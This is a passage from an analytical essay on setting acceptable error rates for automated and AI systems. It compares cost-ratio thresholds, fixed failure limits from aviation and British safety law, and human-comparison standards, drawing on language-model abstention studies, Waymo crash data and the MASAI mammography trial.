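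The evidence on whether models follow a stated penalty is mixed. The 2026 paper tested four leading models of the time from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic on 4,326 questions. They abstained more as t rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Having the model produce two answers and check whether they agreed helped at every penalty. If the answers disagreed and mistakes carried a penalty, the model abstained.

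Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points had almost no effect on the models they tested. The models answered nearly every question, even very hard ones on which the rule required frequent abstention. Explicitly telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

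The models do seem to have something like the confidence that the rule needs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 model. It abstained less when they boosted its confidence signals and more when they suppressed them. They also found that several models took account of an instructed threshold. But Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that study when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, which is above the threshold, and a model following the rule would have answered them all.

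Moon's own experiment suggests how a tester can mistake the effect of a prompt's wording for obedience to the threshold. He tested 12 versions of small open models at a threshold t of 0.75. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate, but it fell by less than one percentage point. It had little room left to rise, but it also fell without the line. A buyer who saw 91% abstention at a single threshold could easily conclude that the model was adjusting to the stakes. The buyer can check this by changing the stakes and seeing whether the answers change.

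Training appears to work better than prompting. An earlier attempt to train one model on many penalties failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to a routine step that divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread. In most groups, this removes the difference between a large penalty and a small one. They dropped the step and gradually scaled down the rewards for high confidence targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%.

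That is a clear response to the target, though 81% is still short of 90%. When He and colleagues pooled the questions from all eight tests, a larger model fell short of its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points. On one of those tests, which consisted of hard factual questions, it fell short by 37 points. Easy questions offset the hard ones in the pooled figure, so a confidence target needs a stated population, like any other limit on errors.

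Somebody also has to choose the threshold, t. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one and that the right penalty depends on context. A made-up meaning for an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty makes a test fair, but it doesn't establish how much a mistake harms the person who relies on the answer.

### Can the harms go on one scale?

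Many people would refuse to say how many wrongly stopped payments equal one undetected fraud. Unpaid rent, lost public money and damaged trust are different kinds of harm, and any number that converts one into another can look arbitrary. Defenders of the decision-theoretic view reply that choosing a threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody has thought about it. An agency that prefers the low threshold to the high one acts as if a fraud outweighs at least 19.8 wrong flags. If its managers find that figure absurd, they have a good reason to change the threshold.

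Pointing out that any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of different errors is a good reply to anyone who wants to run the system without discussing those harms. It is weaker as a defence of the whole view, because an implied ratio describes a choice without showing that the choice was made for good reasons, or that adding up harms was the right way to make it. An agency that set its threshold to comply with a court order would have an implied ratio too. The reply also does not answer someone who thinks the agency should not use such a system at all.

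A better answer is that people often don't need to agree on the ratio. Of the options in the table, the high threshold is best whenever one missed fraud does as much harm as about 1.4 to 19.8 wrong flags. Three officials who put the figure at 2, 6 and 15 should therefore all choose that threshold. A decision curve shows where such ranges begin and end, so people can focus on the disagreements that would change the decision. They still have to decide whom to ask for a ratio, and how.

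### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule compares a cost ratio with a probability, so it works only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 10 in every 100 claims that the system rates as 10% likely to be fraudulent must actually be fraudulent. Many systems produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. A score of 0.8 from the police's face-search software doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person.

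Elkan says that one simple kind of classifier usually gives probabilities that are too extreme but tends to rank cases in the right order. He suggests choosing its cut-off by trying different scores on cases with known outcomes and keeping the one that works best. A cut-off chosen this way may not suit another population. Suppose a model trained on claims from an agency where 10% are fraudulent gives a claim a 50% chance of fraud. At an agency where only 1% are fraudulent, the same evidence justifies a probability of about 8%, assuming that fraudulent claims look the same at both agencies and so do honest ones. If both agencies flag claims with at least a 10% chance of fraud, only the first should flag this one.

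Tests of language models show how much damage poor calibration can do. Wang and colleagues applied the rule to each model's reported confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. At penalties of 10 points and above, this improved the average scores of all ten models on a very hard exam, but every score remained below zero. The models had reported average confidence between 51% and 94% on questions that they mostly got wrong. Moon used labelled questions to correct the confidence estimates before applying the threshold, and the models then answered fewer questions as t rose, as they should. But when the correction and the test used different sets of questions, the models did worse at a t of 0.75 than if they had never answered.

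Training can target this problem directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome.

Under this score, a model that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 points, while one that is 50% confident and wrong loses 0.25. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore rewards a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Supporters of the view can fairly say that bad probabilities are a fault in the estimates, not in the rule. But an operator has to apply the rule using those estimates, so a requirement based on it should also include proof that the model is calibrated on the operator's own cases.

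### Costs that differ from person to person

Elkan's framework lets the cost of an error vary from case to case, whereas a single cost ratio treats every false positive as equally bad. This matters in his example of card fraud, where the bank should refuse larger purchases at a lower chance of fraud because it could lose more. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%.

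Banks know the size of each purchase, but a benefits agency knows much less about what a stopped payment would do to a particular claimant. Depending on their savings, the claimant may hardly notice or may miss the rent. Elkan (2001) notes in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* that when costs vary between cases, they often have to be estimated along with the probabilities. To do this, the agency would have to collect more personal information and apply different thresholds to people whose claims look equally suspicious. This could reduce the total harm, but some claimants would reasonably object to both. A simpler course is to make the error less harmful for everyone, for instance by continuing payments until a caseworker has read the file.

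### A sum can hide who pays

In Pauker and Kassirer's original setting, the same patient faces both the risk of going without a treatment that would help and the risk of having one that does only harm, so it makes sense to weigh one against the other, as people do in their own lives. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978), a review of the field, separates choices by an individual from choices by a group, and reports that clinical applications had mostly concerned individual choices.

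In fraud detection, by contrast, wrong flags harm honest claimants, while most of the gain from catching fraud goes to taxpayers. A positive net benefit means the gains outweigh the losses at the chosen ratio, but the people who lose may receive none of the gains. Net benefit is also the same whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group or repeatedly on the same people.

Defenders can answer by changing the weights. If the agency first treats one fraud as equal to ten wrong flags and then doubles the weight on harm to claimants, one fraud equals five wrong flags. The net benefit of the low threshold drops from 405 to −90, while that of the high threshold is still 502. The agency could also give more weight to the tenth flag on the same person than to the first. The method can easily include these changes, but minimising total harm can't determine how large they should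 be. Someone has to decide how much a loss to one person counts against a gain to another, and the officials who set the threshold are usually affected by neither the loss nor the gain.

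## The view that failures must stay below a fixed, proven limit

Safety engineers would not judge whether a system's errors are acceptable by its benefits alone. A fraud detector could do more good than harm overall while exposing some honest claimants to a serious risk of losing their homes. The engineers think those claimants are entitled to a level of protection that should not be reduced, however much money that would save taxpayers. In their view, a competent body should therefore set the highest failure probability it will accept for each severity of harm. Nobody should use the system until someone has shown that it stays below those limits, however good it might turn out to be.

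### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

Civil aviation has the best-known limits of this kind. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failure conditions by how badly they affect the aircraft and the people on it. A failure condition is an effect, such as the loss of braking, regardless of which faults caused it.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
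|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A benefits agency could use a similar scheme for cases where its system wrongly flags a claimant, counting a second look at the claimant's file as minor and a stopped payment as major. If the agency kept paying until a caseworker had read the file, a wrong flag would drop from major to minor, and the agency could tolerate more wrong flags.

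According to the FAA, the one-in-a-billion figure came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, the British regulators of Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one in a billion hours.

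Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts rather than checking it by flying aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. If two independent circuits each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept the calculated number alone if experience shows that the failure can happen.

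### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires more than staying below a fixed limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances, whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. People may tolerate risks between these levels for the sake of the benefits, but only if those responsible have made them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

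A court defined "reasonably practicable" in a 1949 case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

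This differs from minimising total harm because the scales are deliberately tilted. Suppose the benefits agency judges that one caught fraud outweighs 25 wrong flags. Moving from its low threshold to its high one would spare 3,960 honest claimants but miss 200 more frauds, which count for as much as 5,000 wrong flags. Someone minimising total harm would keep the low threshold. Under the ALARP rule, a cost about a quarter larger than the benefit is hardly gross disproportion, so the agency would have to move to the high one. (The rule covers risks to health and safety, so British law doesn't actually require this of the agency.)

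HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, though it allows a larger imbalance when the initial risk is larger. Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. If a technology is too new to have any, the employer has to weigh risks and costs from first principles. This would apply to many uses of AI.

HSE also describes its numbers as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often forces action first. In practice, the duty to keep reducing risk probably protects people more than the fixed limits do. But the limits have one advantage over a false positive rate, because they apply to a person over a year. A similar limit on wrongly stopped payments would protect a claimant whom a system flags every month, whereas a limit per claim would not.

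### How many trials a proof takes

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for an aircraft system because they know how often its parts fail and can keep the parts independent. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, can't be broken down into parts like these. An alternative is to test the whole model many times and count its failures.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

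(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n is about 3 ÷ p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

A system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials, a system that fails half that often has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Retakes, however, can make the test too easy to pass. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but a developer who could take the test 14 times and report only the best result would have a roughly even chance of getting it certified.

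Everyday limits require only modest testing. The benefits agency could test its 3% cap on wrong flags by auditing 300 honest claimants in each group, and a group would pass with up to three wrong flags. But every group needs its own sample. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, six groups need 18,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000, and dividing each group into three age bands raises the total to 54,000.

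The 3/n rule also means that an error-free test proves little about a small group. The Idemia face-search algorithm confused none of the 60 Black women in the test with a stranger, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5% for Black women under the same conditions.

Proving that a rare harm stays below a limit can take a very large amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. It would take 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, more than 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that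 test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Self-driving cars have since covered about that distance, but in service rather than before release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June. It reported far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but the announcement doesn't give a separate figure for deaths, so the mileage doesn't show that the cars passed the failure-free test. The comparison is also imperfect because, as Quartz (2026) reports, the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout.

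Waymo's experience shows a difficulty with requiring proof by counting before release. If regulators had required the 275 million miles first, Waymo could not have started the taxi service that produced most of the evidence. Defenders of fixed limits can propose releasing a system in stages, starting with few cars on easy roads, or look for a test that needs fewer trials.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

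In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl propose such a test as part of a scheme for regulating AI. They are responding to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which they say require acceptable risk without giving a figure. They want to separate the choice of a limit, which is a value judgement, from the technical work of checking whether a system meets it.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ. It also sets ε, the range of input variation that the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens or different ways of phrasing a request. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, where society accepts that some accidents will still happen. The authority must publish both values and its reasons before testing starts, so that the people affected can contest them.

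In the second stage, a tester calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than the limit δ. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, so an independent body can repeat the test. Developers need a new certificate after any material change.

The test relies on two existing tools. The first, *RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021), takes one input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a truck, and makes perhaps 1,000 copies with small random changes, none larger than ε. The model classifies each copy, and RoMA records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong label.

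Few of the copies may actually fool the model, so counting failures would need a very large sample. RoMA instead measures how close the model comes to failing. It checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do, their average and standard deviation are enough to estimate how often a score would cross a chosen danger line. In one example the average was 0.499, the standard deviation was 0.059 and the line was at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations higher. Roughly 96% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so about 4% of altered copies should produce a confident mistake. (Levy and Katz call the danger line δ as well, but it is a confidence score and has nothing to do with the acceptable failure probability.)

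When the scores don't fit a bell curve, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises every score to a power chosen to bring the distribution closer to one, and checks again. If the scores still don't fit, the tool reports failure. In a test on 10,000 small photographs, fewer than 13% produced scores that fit without the transformation. With it, RoMA gave a result for about 90%. The estimated failure rate was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. Levy and Katz suggest that engineers could set different limits for different categories, with a stricter one for stop signs than for parking signs.

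The second tool, described in *gRoMA* by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), extends the estimate from single inputs to a whole category. It averages the RoMA scores of many representative inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true one. The researchers tested 100 images in each of ten categories. The airplane category scored best, at 99.91%, but the error tolerance was 5%, so the result supports a claim that small disturbances cause mistakes less than about 5.1% of the time, not 0.09%.

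### How much the demonstrations prove

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the best evidence for RoMA's accuracy. It compares RoMA with a method that calculates the failure rate exactly. On six small artificial networks, the two agreed to within one percentage point. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so there was no exact result to check RoMA's answers against. An error of one percentage point may not matter much if the limit is 10%, but it is ten million times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

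Levy and Perl nonetheless use that aviation limit in their main example, an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They work through the example on paper and report no measured failure rate. As they say, Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance. For scores between 0 and 1, estimating an average to within one in a billion with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 billion billion samples.

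RoMA avoids some of this counting by using a bell curve, but it has to assume that the curve holds where there are no data. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores usually lies a little more than three above it. Scores can fit the curve near the average and still include extreme values far more often than it predicts. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

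The certificate also leaves out errors on ordinary, undisturbed inputs. gRoMA starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly, then measures how often a small disturbance changes the answer. The model in the ten-category test was 93.7% accurate, so it misclassified about 6% of the undisturbed test images, and none of those mistakes lowered its gRoMA score. A pedestrian detector that always missed people in wheelchairs could score well for the same reason. A complete limit would also have to cover these errors, which testers can measure by random sampling with the 3/n rule.

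Finally, RoMA assumes that disturbances are random. This suits scratches on a lens or interference on a radio link, but not fraud detection, because fraudsters have reason to search for a change that gets a claim through. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude such attacks, along with fairness and unfamiliar inputs.

Their first stage seems more useful than their second. An authority could set and publish a limit, then require an ordinary random audit instead of RoMA. For error rates of a few percent, that would be practical and easier to check.

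### Field conditions, whole systems and arbitrary numbers

A test result holds only for the conditions tested, and real conditions are often worse. Levy and Perl reply that the certificate states its conditions, and that a monitor should detect when the system leaves them and switch to a safe fallback, such as stopping the car. This is a fair answer if the monitor works, but the monitor also makes errors, so it needs its own error limit.

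Levy and Perl's advice for scores that don't fit a bell curve is more worrying. They suggest either testing every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the conditions until the scores fit. For small language models, random typing errors produced scores that didn't fit, whereas replacing words with similar ones usually produced scores that did, so they suggest certifying the model for word replacements. They want the certificate to identify whatever it doesn't cover. But people who use a text service will make typing errors, and the conditions in a requirement should depend on what the system will encounter in use, not on what a statistical tool can handle.

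A limit on one component is also not a limit on the harm. Levy and Perl address this with a risk budget, in which the failure probability under each condition counts in proportion to how often the condition occurs:

total risk ≈ sum of (share of time in a condition × failure probability in that condition) ≤ δ

If glare affects 1% of driving hours and the camera fails once in every 100 million hours of glare, these failures use up a tenth of a budget of one failure per billion driving hours. The budget must also cover the brakes and other components. Aviation engineers likewise start with the harm to the whole aircraft and divide the allowed failure rate among its systems.

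The method becomes much harder to apply when people are part of the system. In police face searches, the serious harm is a wrongful arrest, which depends on the operator and the investigator as well as the software. Suppose the software returns a stranger in one search in 100 and operators accept one wrong face in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one accepted stranger in 10,000 searches, but only if the two errors are independent. They are unlikely to be, because the software picks out lookalikes, the faces most likely to fool a person. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors. Assumptions about people can also put a failure in the wrong severity class. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation of the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, so it had classed that failure as major.

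Critics can also fairly call the limits arbitrary. The one-in-a-billion figure depends on a guess that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. HSE considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. That figure comes from ministers' judgment that the risk from a group of plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable.

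Defenders can answer that even a rough limit, if fixed in advance, stops people from changing it once they dislike the results. With a published limit on false positives, the UK police chiefs would at least have had to show that their lower face-search threshold met it. The FAA also defends keeping the Concorde figures on the grounds that aircraft built to them, with fail-safe designs, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record doesn't justify limits for AI. Levy and Perl concede that uses such as emergency medical triage have no agreed failure rate and no accident history from which to derive one, and they call for public deliberation to settle the figures.

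### Harms too rare to count

Some possible harms from AI, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, have no useful failure rate, because there are no past cases to count and nobody could run thousands of realistic trials. Developers of the most capable models therefore make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, for instance because people who used it in a controlled trial got no closer to making a weapon than people who didn't. Or they may argue that safeguards would stop anyone from using the ability. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach. Developers who sign it define risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and must explain why the risk at a given tier is acceptable, allowing a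 margin for error. A model can be tested against these tiers and fail, but they limit what it can do, not how often it causes harm. Experts still have to judge whether a tier is in the right place. Aviation regulators also rely on judgement, but they can check it against decades of accident records.

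## The view that a system must do at least as well as people

Supporters of the comparative view judge a system against the people it would replace, because those people keep making errors while a regulator waits for proof that the system stays below a fixed limit. They consider the system acceptable if it errs no more often than people do, and argue that refusing it would lose lives or money. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents road-safety offices in US states. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

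Refusing to allow a system until it is flawless can lead to a lot of harm. Waymo estimates that by the end of June 2026 its driverless taxis had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is right, and people would otherwise have made the same trips with average drivers, there would have been about 841 more of these crashes if a regulator had insisted on flawless cars. Waymo also cites a RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

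Comparing a system with people can also avoid an argument about cost ratios. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers, choosing suspicious claims by hand, flag 6% of honest claimants and find 60% of the frauds. At its low threshold, the system flags 5% and finds 90%, so it is better on both counts, however many wrong flags one fraud is worth. But at the high threshold it flags 1% and finds 70%, which is also better on both counts, so the comparison doesn't settle which threshold to use. If the caseworkers flagged only 3% of honest claimants, the low threshold would find more frauds but wrongly flag more people, and the agency would need a cost ratio to decide whether it was better than the caseworkers.

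### Turning human eyesight into a test

A tester can check whether a system is "as good as a person" only after somebody specifies the task and measures how well people do it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) does this for software that recognises objects in images. If a change to an image doesn't alter a person's judgement, it must not alter the software's output either. For example, the software should recognise a car through a frosted windscreen because people can.

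To find out how much frost and other changes people can cope with, the researchers scored each altered image from 0 to 1 by how much visible detail it had lost. They then recruited about 2,000 people online, who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. Some photographs were originals, and the rest had one of eight changes: frost, blur, noise, compression, altered brightness or contrast, or one of two shifts in colour. For each change, the researchers looked for the score at which people started to do significantly worse.

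For frost, that score was 0.84, so a model's accuracy on frosted photographs scoring up to 0.84 must be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement, for consistency, is that on photographs scoring up to 0.91 the model must keep its original answer as often as it does when the frost is barely noticeable. The consistency test doesn't need correct labels, so an operator could run it on its own images.

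None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Many of the shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used model, was right on 99.6% of the original photographs and 99.1% of the frosted ones. Accuracy fell more on a set of small, blurry pictures, where one model dropped from 99% to 91% when the contrast changed.

The rule is a good way to find weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss, but it can't be the whole requirement, because it compares a model only with itself. Hu and colleagues describe a model that recognises one image in three, both before and after a change in brightness, and passes the accuracy test. A buyer would also need a limit on errors in unaltered images. The human limits also don't transfer well between kinds of image, since people tolerated frost up to 0.84 on the larger photographs but only 0.61 on the small ones. They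 had a fifth of a second to look, and with longer they would probably cope with more frost, which would make the standard for the machine stricter.

### Fewer crashes, or a careful driver?

In road law, the comparison with people covers a driver's whole performance instead of single judgements. Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to draw up ethical rules for self-driving cars. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission concluded that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do, which it called a positive balance of risk. On its own, this test would allow a car that killed many fewer passengers but a few more pedestrians than human drivers do.

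Britain set a more demanding human benchmark in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government must write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and overall safety better than the average driver's. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

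The government published its draft principles for consultation in June. *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Act would let ministers set a higher standard, as some respondents wanted. The government declined, mainly because nobody had defined a higher standard that a tester could measure, and because it expected extra demands to delay the vehicles and their benefits. Under one of the ten draft principles, vehicles should also avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would rule out protecting passengers by shifting risk onto pedestrians. The consultation closed in September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

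The draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but sets no crash rate. The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. I doubt this follows as easily for a machine as for a person.

A driving test works for people because someone who handles the tested situations well can usually handle untested ones. But a machine can drive smoothly for an hour and then fail in a way no person would.

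### Waymo's crashes against everyone else's

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of outcomes. It divides the number of crashes it must report to the federal regulator by the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

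| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Any injury, pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval extends up to about nine crashes, far below 58. Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own.

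Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the reports on 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

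IIHS's results varied by city, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than people's in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injury crashes and a longer period. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that IIHS's low figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. Both studies support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers where they operate, though how much safer depends on the city and on which crashes are counted.

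### A margin for being no worse

Medical studies can randomly assign people to the machine or to usual care, which road studies can't do. The MASAI trial did this for breast screening in Sweden. Lund University explains that two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that earlier results showed a 44% cut in reading work.

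No trial can prove that a new method is exactly as good as an old one, because every measured rate is uncertain. Researchers instead choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration they are willing to accept, and test whether they can rule out anything worse:

upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (new error rate ÷ old error rate) < 1 + margin

MASAI's error measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the rates with and without AI had to be below 1.20. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and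 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI-supported method passed.

The result passed narrowly. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, although some headlines announced that AI cuts them by 12%. With a margin of 15%, the same result would have failed. At the rate found with standard screening, a 20% increase, the most the trial's margin allowed, would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Whether that is acceptable in return for 44% less reading is a value judgement.

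Even a trial of this size was too small for a method that only equalled the radiologists to pass. If both groups had had about 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33. For a method with equal counts to pass, a trial would need roughly 130,000 women in each group, or about 480,000 with a margin of 10%. With no margin, as in Hu and colleagues' test, a model that lost no accuracy would pass only about one time in 20. Their finding that all 13 models failed is therefore weaker evidence against the models than it seems.

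The other results favour the AI. Gommers and colleagues found recall of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a false positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Finding more cancers raises recall even if the number of interval cancers hardly changes. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have been growing too slowly to do harm. Longer follow-up could show how many women benefited.

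Margins can also accumulate. If a hospital replaced its system five times and compared each new one only with the last, a 10% margin would allow each replacement to miss 10% more cancers than the one before. The fifth could then miss 61% more than the original radiologists did. A requirement should therefore keep the original human rate as the baseline.

### Which human, and who measured them?

MASAI compared the AI with what the women would otherwise have had, which was two specialists. Comparing a system with the available alternative seems right, but the standard this sets varies from place to place. In a region with no radiologists, the alternative may be no screening, and insisting on a specialist's standard would deny women a useful test. The natural comparison for a driverless taxi is a sober professional driver, but Waymo says that no public data exist on the crash rates of taxi or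 ride-hailing drivers, so it compares its cars with human drivers in general.

Britain's draft principles could run into the same difficulty. Under them, any comparison should use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. As a rough guide, Waymo's injury-crash rate is less than a fifth of the average, so careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average ones to match it. They may be much safer, but they would still be in crashes that other people cause. Newer cars don't explain much of the gap either. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

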